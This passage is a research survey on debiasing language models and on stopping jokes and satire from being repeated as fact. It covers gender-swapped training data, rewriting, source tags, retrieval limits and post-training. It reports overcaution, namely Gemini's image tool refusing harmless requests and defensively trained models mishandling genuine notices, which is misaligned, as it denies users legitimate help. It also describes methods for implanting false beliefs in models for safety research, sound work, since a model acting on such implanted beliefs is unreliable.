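Görge and colleagues then tested whether their edited text improved models. They gave three existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, further training on the gender-swapped text, from which they had also removed strongly worded stereotypes. Earlier studies had often compared such a model only with the same model before the extra training. They added a control model that received the same training on similar, unedited text.

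The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns give the female share of the gendered words the model used when completing sentences such as "The nurse is a …".

| Further training | CrowS-Pairs (%) | BBQ bias score | Female words, stereotypically male jobs (%) | Female words, stereotypically female jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 0.112 | 21 | 71 |
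| Unchanged text | 60.3 | 0.016 | 20 | 60 |
| Plain swaps | 63.1 | 0.056 | 64 | 85 |
| Careful swaps | 62.5 | 0.077 | 53 | 74 |

Both bias scores fell when the model trained on swapped text, but they fell further when it trained on unchanged text. Without that control, the swaps would have seemed to work. Results for the smaller models were mixed. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, swapped text did better than unchanged text on both tests, but for the smallest model, plain swaps made both scores worse than no extra training did.

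The effect is much clearer in the job sentences. Careful swaps brought stereotypically male jobs close to an even split, while unchanged text did not. The swaps also made stereotypically female jobs more female. The researchers had replaced male words with female ones but not the reverse, so the result matches the last row of the invented example. A single average over all the jobs could have hidden this result.

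Plain swaps can also damage a model's language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having a larger model rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They then used the small model they wanted to improve to estimate how uncertain each sentence's meaning was, discarded the most uncertain 30 per cent, and trained the small model on the rest.

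The original BERT preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one in 79.9 per cent of cases. Plain swaps cut this to 68.4 per cent, while swaps with added context cut it only to 78.7. BERT's StereoSet bias score fell from 60.0 to 58.6 with plain swaps and to 57.8 with added context. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, except that its CrowS-Pairs score was slightly closer to 50 with plain swaps. Added context therefore mostly avoided the damage that plain swaps did to language ability, and did little more to reduce bias. The comparison did not include a model trained further on unchanged text, so some of the fall in bias could be due to the extra training alone.

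### Swapping before pretraining

To test a swap at the stage where stereotypes form, researchers have to pretrain a separate model on each version of the text, which takes a lot of computing. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced this by using a small BERT-like model and a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each run took about 30 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

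Researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59 per cent larger. In a control run, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both runs reduced the model's language ability by about the same amount, but the swapped copies clearly lowered the bias score, while the duplicates lowered it only a little. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results for the swapped copies.

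The control matters because models that are worse at language also tend to have lower bias scores. Across nine models trained on similarly small corpora, the correlation between language ability and bias was 0.83. Anything that reduces a model's language ability could therefore seem to make it fairer.

A more flexible method used a language model to change references to race as well as gender throughout the corpus. It lowered bias more than the plain swaps and slightly improved language ability, perhaps because the rewriting model also tidied up badly written sentences.

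Swaps thus worked more reliably for Trhlik and colleagues than for Görge and colleagues. One possible reason is that Görge and colleagues used models that had already learned stereotypes from trillions of tokens, and another 18.7 million may be too few to undo that. But the experiments also differed in other ways, since Trhlik and colleagues added swapped copies in both directions and their models were too small for tests that involve writing stories.

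Trhlik and colleagues also removed toxic sentences, which made up 3.4 per cent of the corpus. This lowered the bias score more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. The 4chan results are consistent with this, because those models also did better without toxic text before any instruction, steering or post-training. Training on 4chan text helped only after one of these was applied, and Trhlik and colleagues measured models that had received none of them.

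### Rewriting offensive text

Rewriting is meant to remove abuse from a text while keeping its information. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines the task as producing a version of each text that meets some condition, such as not being toxic, and differs from the original as little as possible. The researchers prompted a language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, to do this.

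In one study, a language model rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages, each a post and a reply, from 4chan's politics board. Rewriting lowered the average Perspective score from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conversations that the same model wrote from scratch scored 0.14. The rewritten messages remained about as varied as the originals, while the conversations written from scratch repeated one another's phrases about three times as much.

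To check whether the facts had survived, Jiang and colleagues had the model that rewrote the messages turn facts from them into quiz questions. A smaller model trained on the rewritten text answered 92 per cent of 5,000 such questions correctly, more than before the training. Because the same model rewrote the messages and chose the facts, the quiz would miss any fact left out of both the rewrite and the questions. The toxicity scores are for the text, not for the trained model's output.

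Another drawback is that rewriting a corpus can take up to about a third as much computing as training a model on it, though developers can reuse the rewritten corpus and train smaller models to do the rewriting.

Rewriting a toxic sentence politely can leave its prejudice intact. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus while keeping the meaning. This lowered the bias score only slightly, much less than deleting those sentences did. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases.

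*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) found that text written by a biased model can pass on the model's bias against a group without ever mentioning that group, so reading the new text may not reveal the bias. Rewriting is still an option, because text from an ordinary, unaltered model lowered bias in the paper's tests. But the risk is a reason to test the rewriting model for prejudice, and then to test the model trained on its output.

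### Narrow knowledge and diffuse prejudice

Deletion works better on sentences that state a stereotype than on patterns spread across ordinary text. The stereotype filter used by Görge and colleagues removed 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences that contained a gendered word, or less than 3 per cent. Most of the remaining sentences state no stereotype, but one like "The nurse finished her shift" still adds to the association between nurses and women that a model learns. To remove that association by deletion, a developer would have to delete ordinary sentences until the numbers of male and female examples matched.

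The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* targeted detailed knowledge of biological threats, which is easier to filter out than a stereotype because it comes from relatively few, recognisable pages. Skill at cyberattacks is probably somewhere between the two in difficulty. Developers can remove pages that describe attacks, but a model may still learn much of the skill from millions of harmless pages about programming.

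## Stopping jokes from being taken as fact

A joke, like detailed knowledge of a pathogen, comes from particular pages that a developer could delete, but those pages are hard to find. A blocklist can catch a slur by matching the word, but the advice to eat "at least one small rock per day" contains only ordinary words. *WISE* (2025), a paper on detecting satire, notes that satirical news copies the style of real news and signals its purpose through subtle cues, such as an absurd scenario.

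Many cues that a remark is a joke come from outside its words. *Sarc7* (2025), which introduces a test covering seven types of sarcasm, explains that the meaning of a sarcastic remark also depends on the speaker's intention and tone, and on what speaker and listener both know. "Lovely weather for a picnic" is sincere on a sunny day and a joke in a downpour, and a program that has only the words can't tell which. On the web, readers get this context from the site's name, the date, the username, the votes and the layout. Text extraction often drops these cues, and so do people who copy an article to another site.

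### The Cwmbran roundabouts

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site in South Wales, and usually publishes a fake story each April Fools' Day. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* (2025), his 2020 story claimed that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black made up the number and a quote from a resident, and marked the story as a prank the same afternoon.

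By the next day, a larger national news site had copied the joke story without permission. Black tried to get the copy taken down, but it stayed online. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reported that Yahoo News UK still carried the story as real news in 2025, and that the news agency UPI seemed to have run it and later removed it. On 1 April 2025, Black searched for the old story and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A website for learner drivers made the same claim.

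Black had labelled the joke correctly, but the claim spread to other pages without the label. A filter that removed every page marked as an April Fools' joke would have deleted the only labelled version and kept the copies. Blocking Cwmbran Life altogether would have done the same, and also removed its real news about the town.

Even a plain statement that a text is made up may not stop chatbots from repeating it as fact. The researcher Thunström invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. According to Mind Matters, which drew on a report in Nature, the papers stated that "this entire paper is made up" and thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Chatbots began describing the disease within weeks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an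 intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it.

Three researchers in India made the same mistake, citing the fake papers in a medical journal article that has since been retracted, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The speed of the chatbots' answers suggests they had looked the disease up. The case does not prove that they ignored the disclaimer, because they may have received only an extract that left it out.

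### When a joke changes what a model has learned

Serious text usually outweighs a single joke in training. If one in 1,000 answers about limescale recommends throwing the kettle into the sea, a model that matches its corpus gives that advice a probability of about 0.001. If the joke were the only answer in the corpus, there would be no serious answers to outweigh it.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training text by how often each claim appears, or by which source looks more trustworthy. A joke is therefore most likely to affect what a model learns if many people repeat it as fact, or if it fills a data void. The risk from data voids is probably greater in retrieval than in training, because a model often fails to retain a fact that appears only once in its training text.

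Researchers have studied repeated myths for longer than they have studied jokes. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions. At the time, larger models tended to give less truthful answers than smaller ones, because they had learned the popular falsehoods better. Post-training has since reduced this kind of error. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 70 per cent on TruthfulQA. That score is weak evidence about the best current models, which may also have trained on the questions.

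*Phare* (2025) describes a newer test that uses Wikipedia articles about pseudoscience, legends and conspiracy theories. The researchers check that none of the claims has scientific consensus behind it, then have a language model restate each one as if it were true. They put these statements into prompts that vary in how strongly they invite agreement. The wording matters because people who believe a myth often build it into their question.

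### Can models recognise a joke?

Language models are now the best programs for detecting sarcasm, but *RAM-SD* (2026) reports that their results depend on the wording of the prompt and that they struggle with cultural nuance. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), concludes that making models larger does not reliably help when sarcasm depends on culture or context. It also cites a test in which sarcasm detection was worse for varieties of English such as Indian English than for ones such as British English. *WISE* calls detecting satirical news an open problem. These judgements are all based on models from 2025 or earlier, so the latest ones may do better.

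Most such tests ask a model whether a text is sarcastic. A search assistant has a harder job, because when a user asks about pizza, it must notice sarcasm without being told to look for it. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to study this situation. It created sarcastic passages that were relevant to a question, to test how models read them as search results.

Recognising a bad source also doesn't help unless the model then discounts it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. The prompt said that a predictor had picked, for example, option D, and gave the predictor's reliability, *r*. When the predictor was wrong, it chose evenly among the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its odds that D is correct by:

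3r / (1 − r)

At a reliability of 25 per cent this equals 1, so the prediction gives no information and the odds should stay the same. At 0 per cent it equals 0, so the model should rule D out. The two models in this test, versions of Gemma and Qwen, moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases. A note that a page is unreliable may therefore affect a model less than the note's author expects.

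Models may also confuse fame with reliability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. This could partly explain the preference Schuster and colleagues found for governments and newspapers, which are usually better known than individuals.

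Developers can try to make a model more suspicious, but it may then reject true information. *Beyond Belief* (2026) measured how often models acted on false notices, such as one announcing that a university had closed and students had to reapply for financial aid by 5 pm. Llama 3.1 8B originally acted on 77.5 per cent of false notices and handled 97.5 per cent of genuine ones correctly. After defensive training, and with a warning about misinformation in its prompt, it acted on 12.9 per cent of the false notices but handled only 76 per cent of the genuine ones correctly.

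Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. If 10 notices in 1,000 are false, the original model acts on about 8 of them and mishandles 25 genuine ones, while the more suspicious model acts on 1 false notice and mishandles 238 genuine ones. The researchers advise against combining the training with the warning.

### Training on text marked false

If jokes are useful examples and hard to delete, a developer might keep them and label them as false. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model learns such a label along with the claim. To find a way to implant false beliefs in models for safety research, they wrote tens of thousands of documents that presented a false claim as true and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

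In some versions, every document began with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. Others had a longer warning that identified the false parts, or one that labeled the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in the most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as a made-up result for a real referendum. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warnings.

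Penman found much the same with Qwen3-8B. The documents contained claims such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and strongly worded labels before and after the text marked all of it as false. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that treated the claim as false. The last row is for Goggles, a method that uses no labels.

| Training | Ed Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
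|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents labelled as fiction | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents without labels, using Goggles | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The labels made almost no difference. The 30 per cent for the dentist has a margin of error of 20 points, so it is weak evidence that labels make things worse. Penman suggests that length may be one reason. If a 50-word label accompanies a document of 950 words, 95 per cent of the training text still presents the claim as true. The model could lower its prediction penalty by learning the claim as part of a fiction, but learning it as a fact lowers the penalty just as much.

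These experiments are much harsher than ordinary pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, and Penman used about 10,000 for the longer tests, whereas a forum joke may appear a handful of times among millions of serious pages. The results show that a label is an unreliable defence when most of the text about a subject is false. They do not mean that one labelled article from The Onion would lead a model to recommend eating rocks.

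Slocum and colleagues found that one kind of label did work. They wrote chats with an instruction telling the model that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. After training on these chats, the model did not believe the claims when the instruction was removed. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, and most web text takes the form of documents.

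Goggles instead changes what the model learns from each document. Training turns a document into small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and Goggles is a separate program that edits them. To build it, Penman told a copy of the model that certain documents were fictional and recorded its answers to questions about them. The program then learned to edit the adjustments so that a model trained on the same documents, without being told they were fictional, would give similar answers. It also worked on documents it had not seen before, and hardly affected the model's knowledge of related true facts.

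Penman tested Goggles only on an 8-billion-parameter model, and only when training a small add-on to it, so nobody yet knows whether it would work in pretraining. A developer would also have to identify the jokes first, since Goggles treats every document that passes through it as fiction.

### Tagging or dropping the source

Tagging a document with its source is easier than judging whether it is true, because the crawler already knows the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put the address before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent, so that the finished model would also work without it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers tagged each training text with its type, language, subject and source.

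Developers have mainly used tags to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Tags for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other tags could also help if they were detailed enough. None of these results shows that a tagged model is less likely to repeat a joke.

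An older paper, *Taken out of context* (2023), suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. Researchers trained models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to one of two news sources. They also included descriptions without a source, which agreed more often with one of the two. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. Unlike the models trained on labelled fiction, these models had seen two versions of each claim and had evidence about which source was usually right.

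Tagging text with its web address would take a developer little work and would help most with sites that publish only satire. A model could learn that claims from The Onion rarely appear elsewhere as fact. But the rock advice came from a geology company's address, so a tag would not have marked it as satire. Tags also would not separate the joke about glue from the sensible reply above it, because both have Reddit's address.

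Dropping satire sites from the corpus has the same weakness, since copies on other sites remain. It also removes text that could teach a model what satire looks like. The experiments with 4chan posts suggest that this loss could matter, because toxicity was easier to detect in models that had trained on toxic text. Satire may not work the same way.

### Choosing what to retrieve and when to answer

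When the problem is a retrieved page, the operator can change which pages the system uses or have it give no answer. Google did both after May 2024. It announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions that should not get an AI Overview and limits on satire and humour. It also reduced the use of forum posts and other user-written content where they might give misleading advice, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not been helpful. It tightened the existing restrictions for health questions.

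Limits on forum posts can also shut out first-hand advice that no official page offers. Someone repairing an old washing machine may find the answer only in a forum thread. Ranking established sources higher avoids some of that loss, but it would have failed in the Cwmbran case, where the correction appeared on the small local site but not on the national one. A search system might do better by tracing copies back to the original article and applying its label to all of them.

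Giving no answer loses the least when the question falls into a data void, because there is little good information to withhold and the user can still look through the ordinary search results. But data voids can be hard to detect. A question about roundabouts in Wales doesn't seem odd the way one about eating rocks does, and several news sites seemed to agree on the answer.

Google's announcement did not give error rates from before and after the changes. Later cases show that the changes did not solve the problem. The Cwmbran answer appeared about ten months afterwards. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025), a study in which 22 public broadcasters assessed AI answers about news, reports that Google's Gemini chatbot cited a satirical radio segment on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine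 trust by getting answers wrong* adds that the link went to an unrelated newspaper's video.

Thomas Germain, a journalist who co-hosts a BBC podcast, also filled a void on purpose, with a blog post about winning a nonexistent hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Google replied that most such examples are searches people would not really make. That is a fair point about how often these errors occur, but people do search for rare diseases and local facts.

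### How accurate are AI Overviews now?

For the same article, The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the feature used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
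|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

Oumi says a program saved each overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used one language model to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and another to judge whether the passages supported every claim in it. In February, only 39 per cent of the overviews that Oumi could assess were both correct and fully supported.

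An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi counted an overview as unsupported if even one extra detail was missing from the linked passages, and it could not see everything that Google's model had read. If the model used another part of the page, the audit would have overstated the problem. The judges can also make mistakes, and Oumi describes checking only small samples by hand. Still, a link that does not support the answer is little help to a user trying to check it.

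Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This addresses the errors but not the choice of questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one model got wrong, so accuracy on everyday searches may be higher. Google has also released newer models since the audit.

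The audit tested factual questions, not satire, so a high score on it would not rule out another answer like the one about glue. Oumi's check for support would have passed that answer, because the advice did appear in the Reddit comment. To measure how well a system handles jokes, a tester would need questions for which the closest match on the web is a joke. The tester would also need similar questions with serious answers, to catch a system that has stopped answering.

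## Correcting prejudice after pretraining

Limiting what a search system retrieves can keep a joke out of an answer, but it does little about an association that a model learned from millions of ordinary sentences. Pretraining the model again on different text is slow and expensive, so developers usually train the existing model further or control what it writes when someone uses it.

A single prompt can show what each method changes. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, an unfinished sentence in which a new lead surgeon walks into an operating room and all the nurses look to someone. The model completed it with "him for guidance". A single "him" is reasonable, but the model would be biased if it wrote "him" almost every time.

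### Training on answers, preferences and principles

In the simplest kind of post-training, people write or choose good responses, and the training program makes each token in them more probable, using the same penalty as in pretraining. If a developer adds 100 continuations of the surgeon sentence, half with "her" and half with "him", the penalty is lowest when the model gives the two words equal probability. But nobody can write examples for every occupation, so the developer has to hope that the model generalises from surgeons to plumbers.

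In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people prefer "her" to "him" in 75 per cent of comparisons, the reward model learns to score "her" about 1.1 points higher. Further training makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

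Asking people to compare answers works well for faults they can see in one answer, such as an insult. But someone choosing between "him for guidance" and "her for guidance" in a sentence about a surgeon has no good reason to prefer either. If people choose at random, the model gets no signal to change. If they always choose "her" to counter the stereotype, the model learns to make every surgeon a woman. To teach an even split, the developer would have to reward sets of answers instead of single ones.

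Constitutional AI can replace some of the human judgements with written rules. A model criticises answers using the rules, and developers use its criticisms for training. Under a rule against gender stereotypes about jobs, the model might object to an answer that calls a surgeon "him" and suggest "the surgeon" instead. Outsiders can read the rules if the developer publishes them, but the results depend on how the model applies them.

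All three methods require access to the model's internal numbers. Raheem notes that training a model to be harmless can also make it refuse innocent requests.

### Instructions at the time of use

Anyone using a model can add an instruction such as "Don't assume anyone's gender", which might change "him" to "them". This takes almost no effort, but it can stop the model from using information that it should use.

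In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect with BBQ, the multiple-choice test about short scenes. They told some models to use only the text provided and to be aware of possible bias. When the scene didn't contain the answer, this instruction cut the error rate of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 1.30 to 0.16 per cent. When the scene did contain the answer, the error rate rose from 11.06 to 29.15 per cent, mostly because the model replied that the answer was unknown.

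Likewise, if an earlier sentence had introduced the surgeon as Maria, "her" would be correct, and a model that avoided the pronoun would be failing to use that information.

### Scoring words as the model writes

Another option is to have a second model check the answer while the first one writes it. Raheem used a process reward model, a type of program that researchers first developed to score individual steps in mathematical solutions. Here each word counts as a step, and the scoring model rates its fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. (In this study, the scoring model was GPT-4o-mini with a special prompt, not a model trained for the task.)

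Raheem tested three methods. The first picks the best of several candidate words. In the second, the scoring model explains what is wrong with a word so that the model that chose it can revise it. In the third, the model that chose the word checks it against written principles. The table shows average fairness scores when the models filled in one missing word in each of 100 English sentences.

| Model | No treatment | Best of eight words | Criticise and revise | Check against principles |
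|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

Picking from eight candidates did not help the small models, because their candidates were nearly identical.

The gains were smaller when the models wrote 20 words freely. In the surgeon sentence, which was written this way, picking the best of three candidate words left GPT-4o-mini's "him" in place, while the other two methods changed it to "her". Across all the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with either of the two better methods. The small models often became incoherent when a program interrupted them at every word.

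Criticising and revising took about 2.2 model calls per word instead of one. To save work, Raheem added a quick check that let harmless words through. It flagged 13 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's words but 95.5 per cent of Gemma's. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the check raised the total to 2.7 calls per word, because checking every word took more calls than it saved.

Raheem calls the revising method "a patch, not a cure", and its fairness scores are weak evidence that people would find the answers fairer. The method keeps a new word only if the scoring model rates it higher overall. The same model grades the result, and no people rated the answers. The scoring model also gave "her" a perfect 1.00 and "him" 0.30, so a system that made every surgeon a woman would get a perfect score.

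### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still rely on it in other tasks. The best-known evidence is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Llama. GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on existing tests. When the text of a BBQ question did not contain the answer, it correctly said there was not enough information 98 per cent of the time.

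The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Their version gives a model two group words and a list of other words, and asks it to put one of the group words next to each item. For "girl" and "boy" with school subjects, the score is:

bias = (humanities given to "girl" / all subjects given to "girl") + (sciences given to "boy" / all subjects given to "boy") − 1

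A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the group words were "black" and "white", it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it had rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. In a similar test for the surgeon prompt, the model might choose which of the two should operate and which should comfort the patient's family.

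The word test and the decision test each showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Bai and colleagues report overall *t* statistics of 76.39 for words and 36.25 for decisions, but these grow with the number of prompts. Dividing each by the square root of the number of responses gives effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations. The decision effect implies that about 61 per cent of decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased model. The models refused about a fifth of the decisions but none of the word tests.

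In GPT-4, the two kinds of bias were correlated. A one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices could have influenced its decision.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, argue that direct questions can also reveal bias if they make the model compare groups. They converted existing tests into two forms. In one, for example, the model must say whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and in the other, whether it should hire Mary or James. Models generally showed much more bias when they had to choose, unless the text contained enough information to settle the question. Comparing people, rather than asking indirectly, may therefore explain part of the contrast that Bai and colleagues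 found.

### Results for newer models

Several teams have since repeated the word test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested newer models from four companies on 15 of the original stereotypes. They compared scores with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

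| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while the OpenAI figures come from two different models. Reasoning did not weaken associations between words unrelated to social groups. Apsel and Jones suggest reasoning may help a model apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training.

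A high score on the word test doesn't always indicate prejudice. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) had models match Dutch street slang and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with and without a migration background. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87. Forty Dutch people who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84, and their answers suggested that many had noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them deliberately. Much of the slang comes from languages that migrants brought to the Netherlands, so a model could score highly just by knowing this.

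*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the decision test on models from 2026. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose between two candidates who differed only in which of China's 34 provincial-level regions they came from. The nine tasks covered education, work and social life. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, candidates from one region won every comparison and those from another lost every one.

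These results show how consistent the preferences were but not how strong, because a model forced to choose can give the same answer every time even when its preference is tiny. One kind of test is also not enough. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest differences between regions when it rated people's traits, but some of the largest when it chose between candidates.

### Biased answers without biased words

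Reasoning doesn't always reduce bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it increased bias when open models had to choose between groups, and made little difference when the models considered one group at a time. The tasks and most of the models differed from those used by Apsel and Jones, so both results could be right.

Ramineni and colleagues collected about 251,000 pieces of reasoning that two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote while answering BBQ questions. Another language model labelled each piece for behaviours such as making assumptions about a group, bringing in outside knowledge about groups, and overthinking. Overthinking meant repeated second-guessing or going back to the same options more than three times. An answer counted as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype.

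Suppose a model is asked whether the lead surgeon in a text is a man or a woman. It writes that the text doesn't reveal this and that the question may be a trick, switches between the two answers, and ends with "a man". A filter for prejudiced language would not flag this response, because the model never writes that surgeons are usually men.

Only 0.72 per cent of the Qwen3 models' answers were biased, and overthinking was the strongest predictor of bias. When overthinking occurred together with assumptions or outside knowledge about a group, the share of biased answers reached about 30 per cent. Assumptions about groups were not a significant predictor overall, but they mattered when the text didn't contain the answer. So the wording of the reasoning still helps identify biased answers, but checking only for prejudiced statements would miss many of them.

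The study doesn't prove that overthinking causes bias, because a confusing question could cause both. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

The labels can still help to screen answers. The researchers generated eight answers to each question, discarded those whose reasoning looked likely to lead to bias, and took the most common of the rest. For Llama 3 8B, the share of biased answers was 13.4 per cent with a single answer, 12.4 per cent with an ordinary majority vote and 7.4 per cent with screening. Accuracy rose from 66 to 77 per cent, but the system had to write and check eight answers for each question. The researchers also developed and tested the method on the same set of questions.

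Voting suits questions with a correct answer, but it could worsen the skew in the surgeon sentence. If a model writes "him" 60 per cent of the time, "him" will be the majority choice in about 73 per cent of votes held among nine answers.

### Gemini's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google added a tool for generating pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after its launch.

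The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not return people of only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

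The type of error supports this account. Pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers on the web overwhelmingly show white people, so a model that matched its training images would have drawn them that way. The developers added the racial variety later, through tuning. Removing prejudiced pages from the crawl would not have fixed the fault, and adding more pictures of Vikings might not have either if the tuning still overrode them. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning was further training, hidden instructions or both.

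A rule about varying the people in generated pictures has to take account of the request. A mixture of women and men is sensible for "a surgeon" but would be wrong for "the surgeons at a London hospital in 1850", and if a user asks for a woman, every picture should show one. Developers can test for overcorrection by including specific requests like the last two alongside open-ended ones.

### Hidden or removed?

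Some researchers think that post-training mostly hides prejudice. They can point to Hofmann and colleagues, who found covert dialect bias in models whose statements about African Americans were positive, and to Yahia and colleagues, who found stereotyped preferences that survived post-training. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training can even increase hidden bias.

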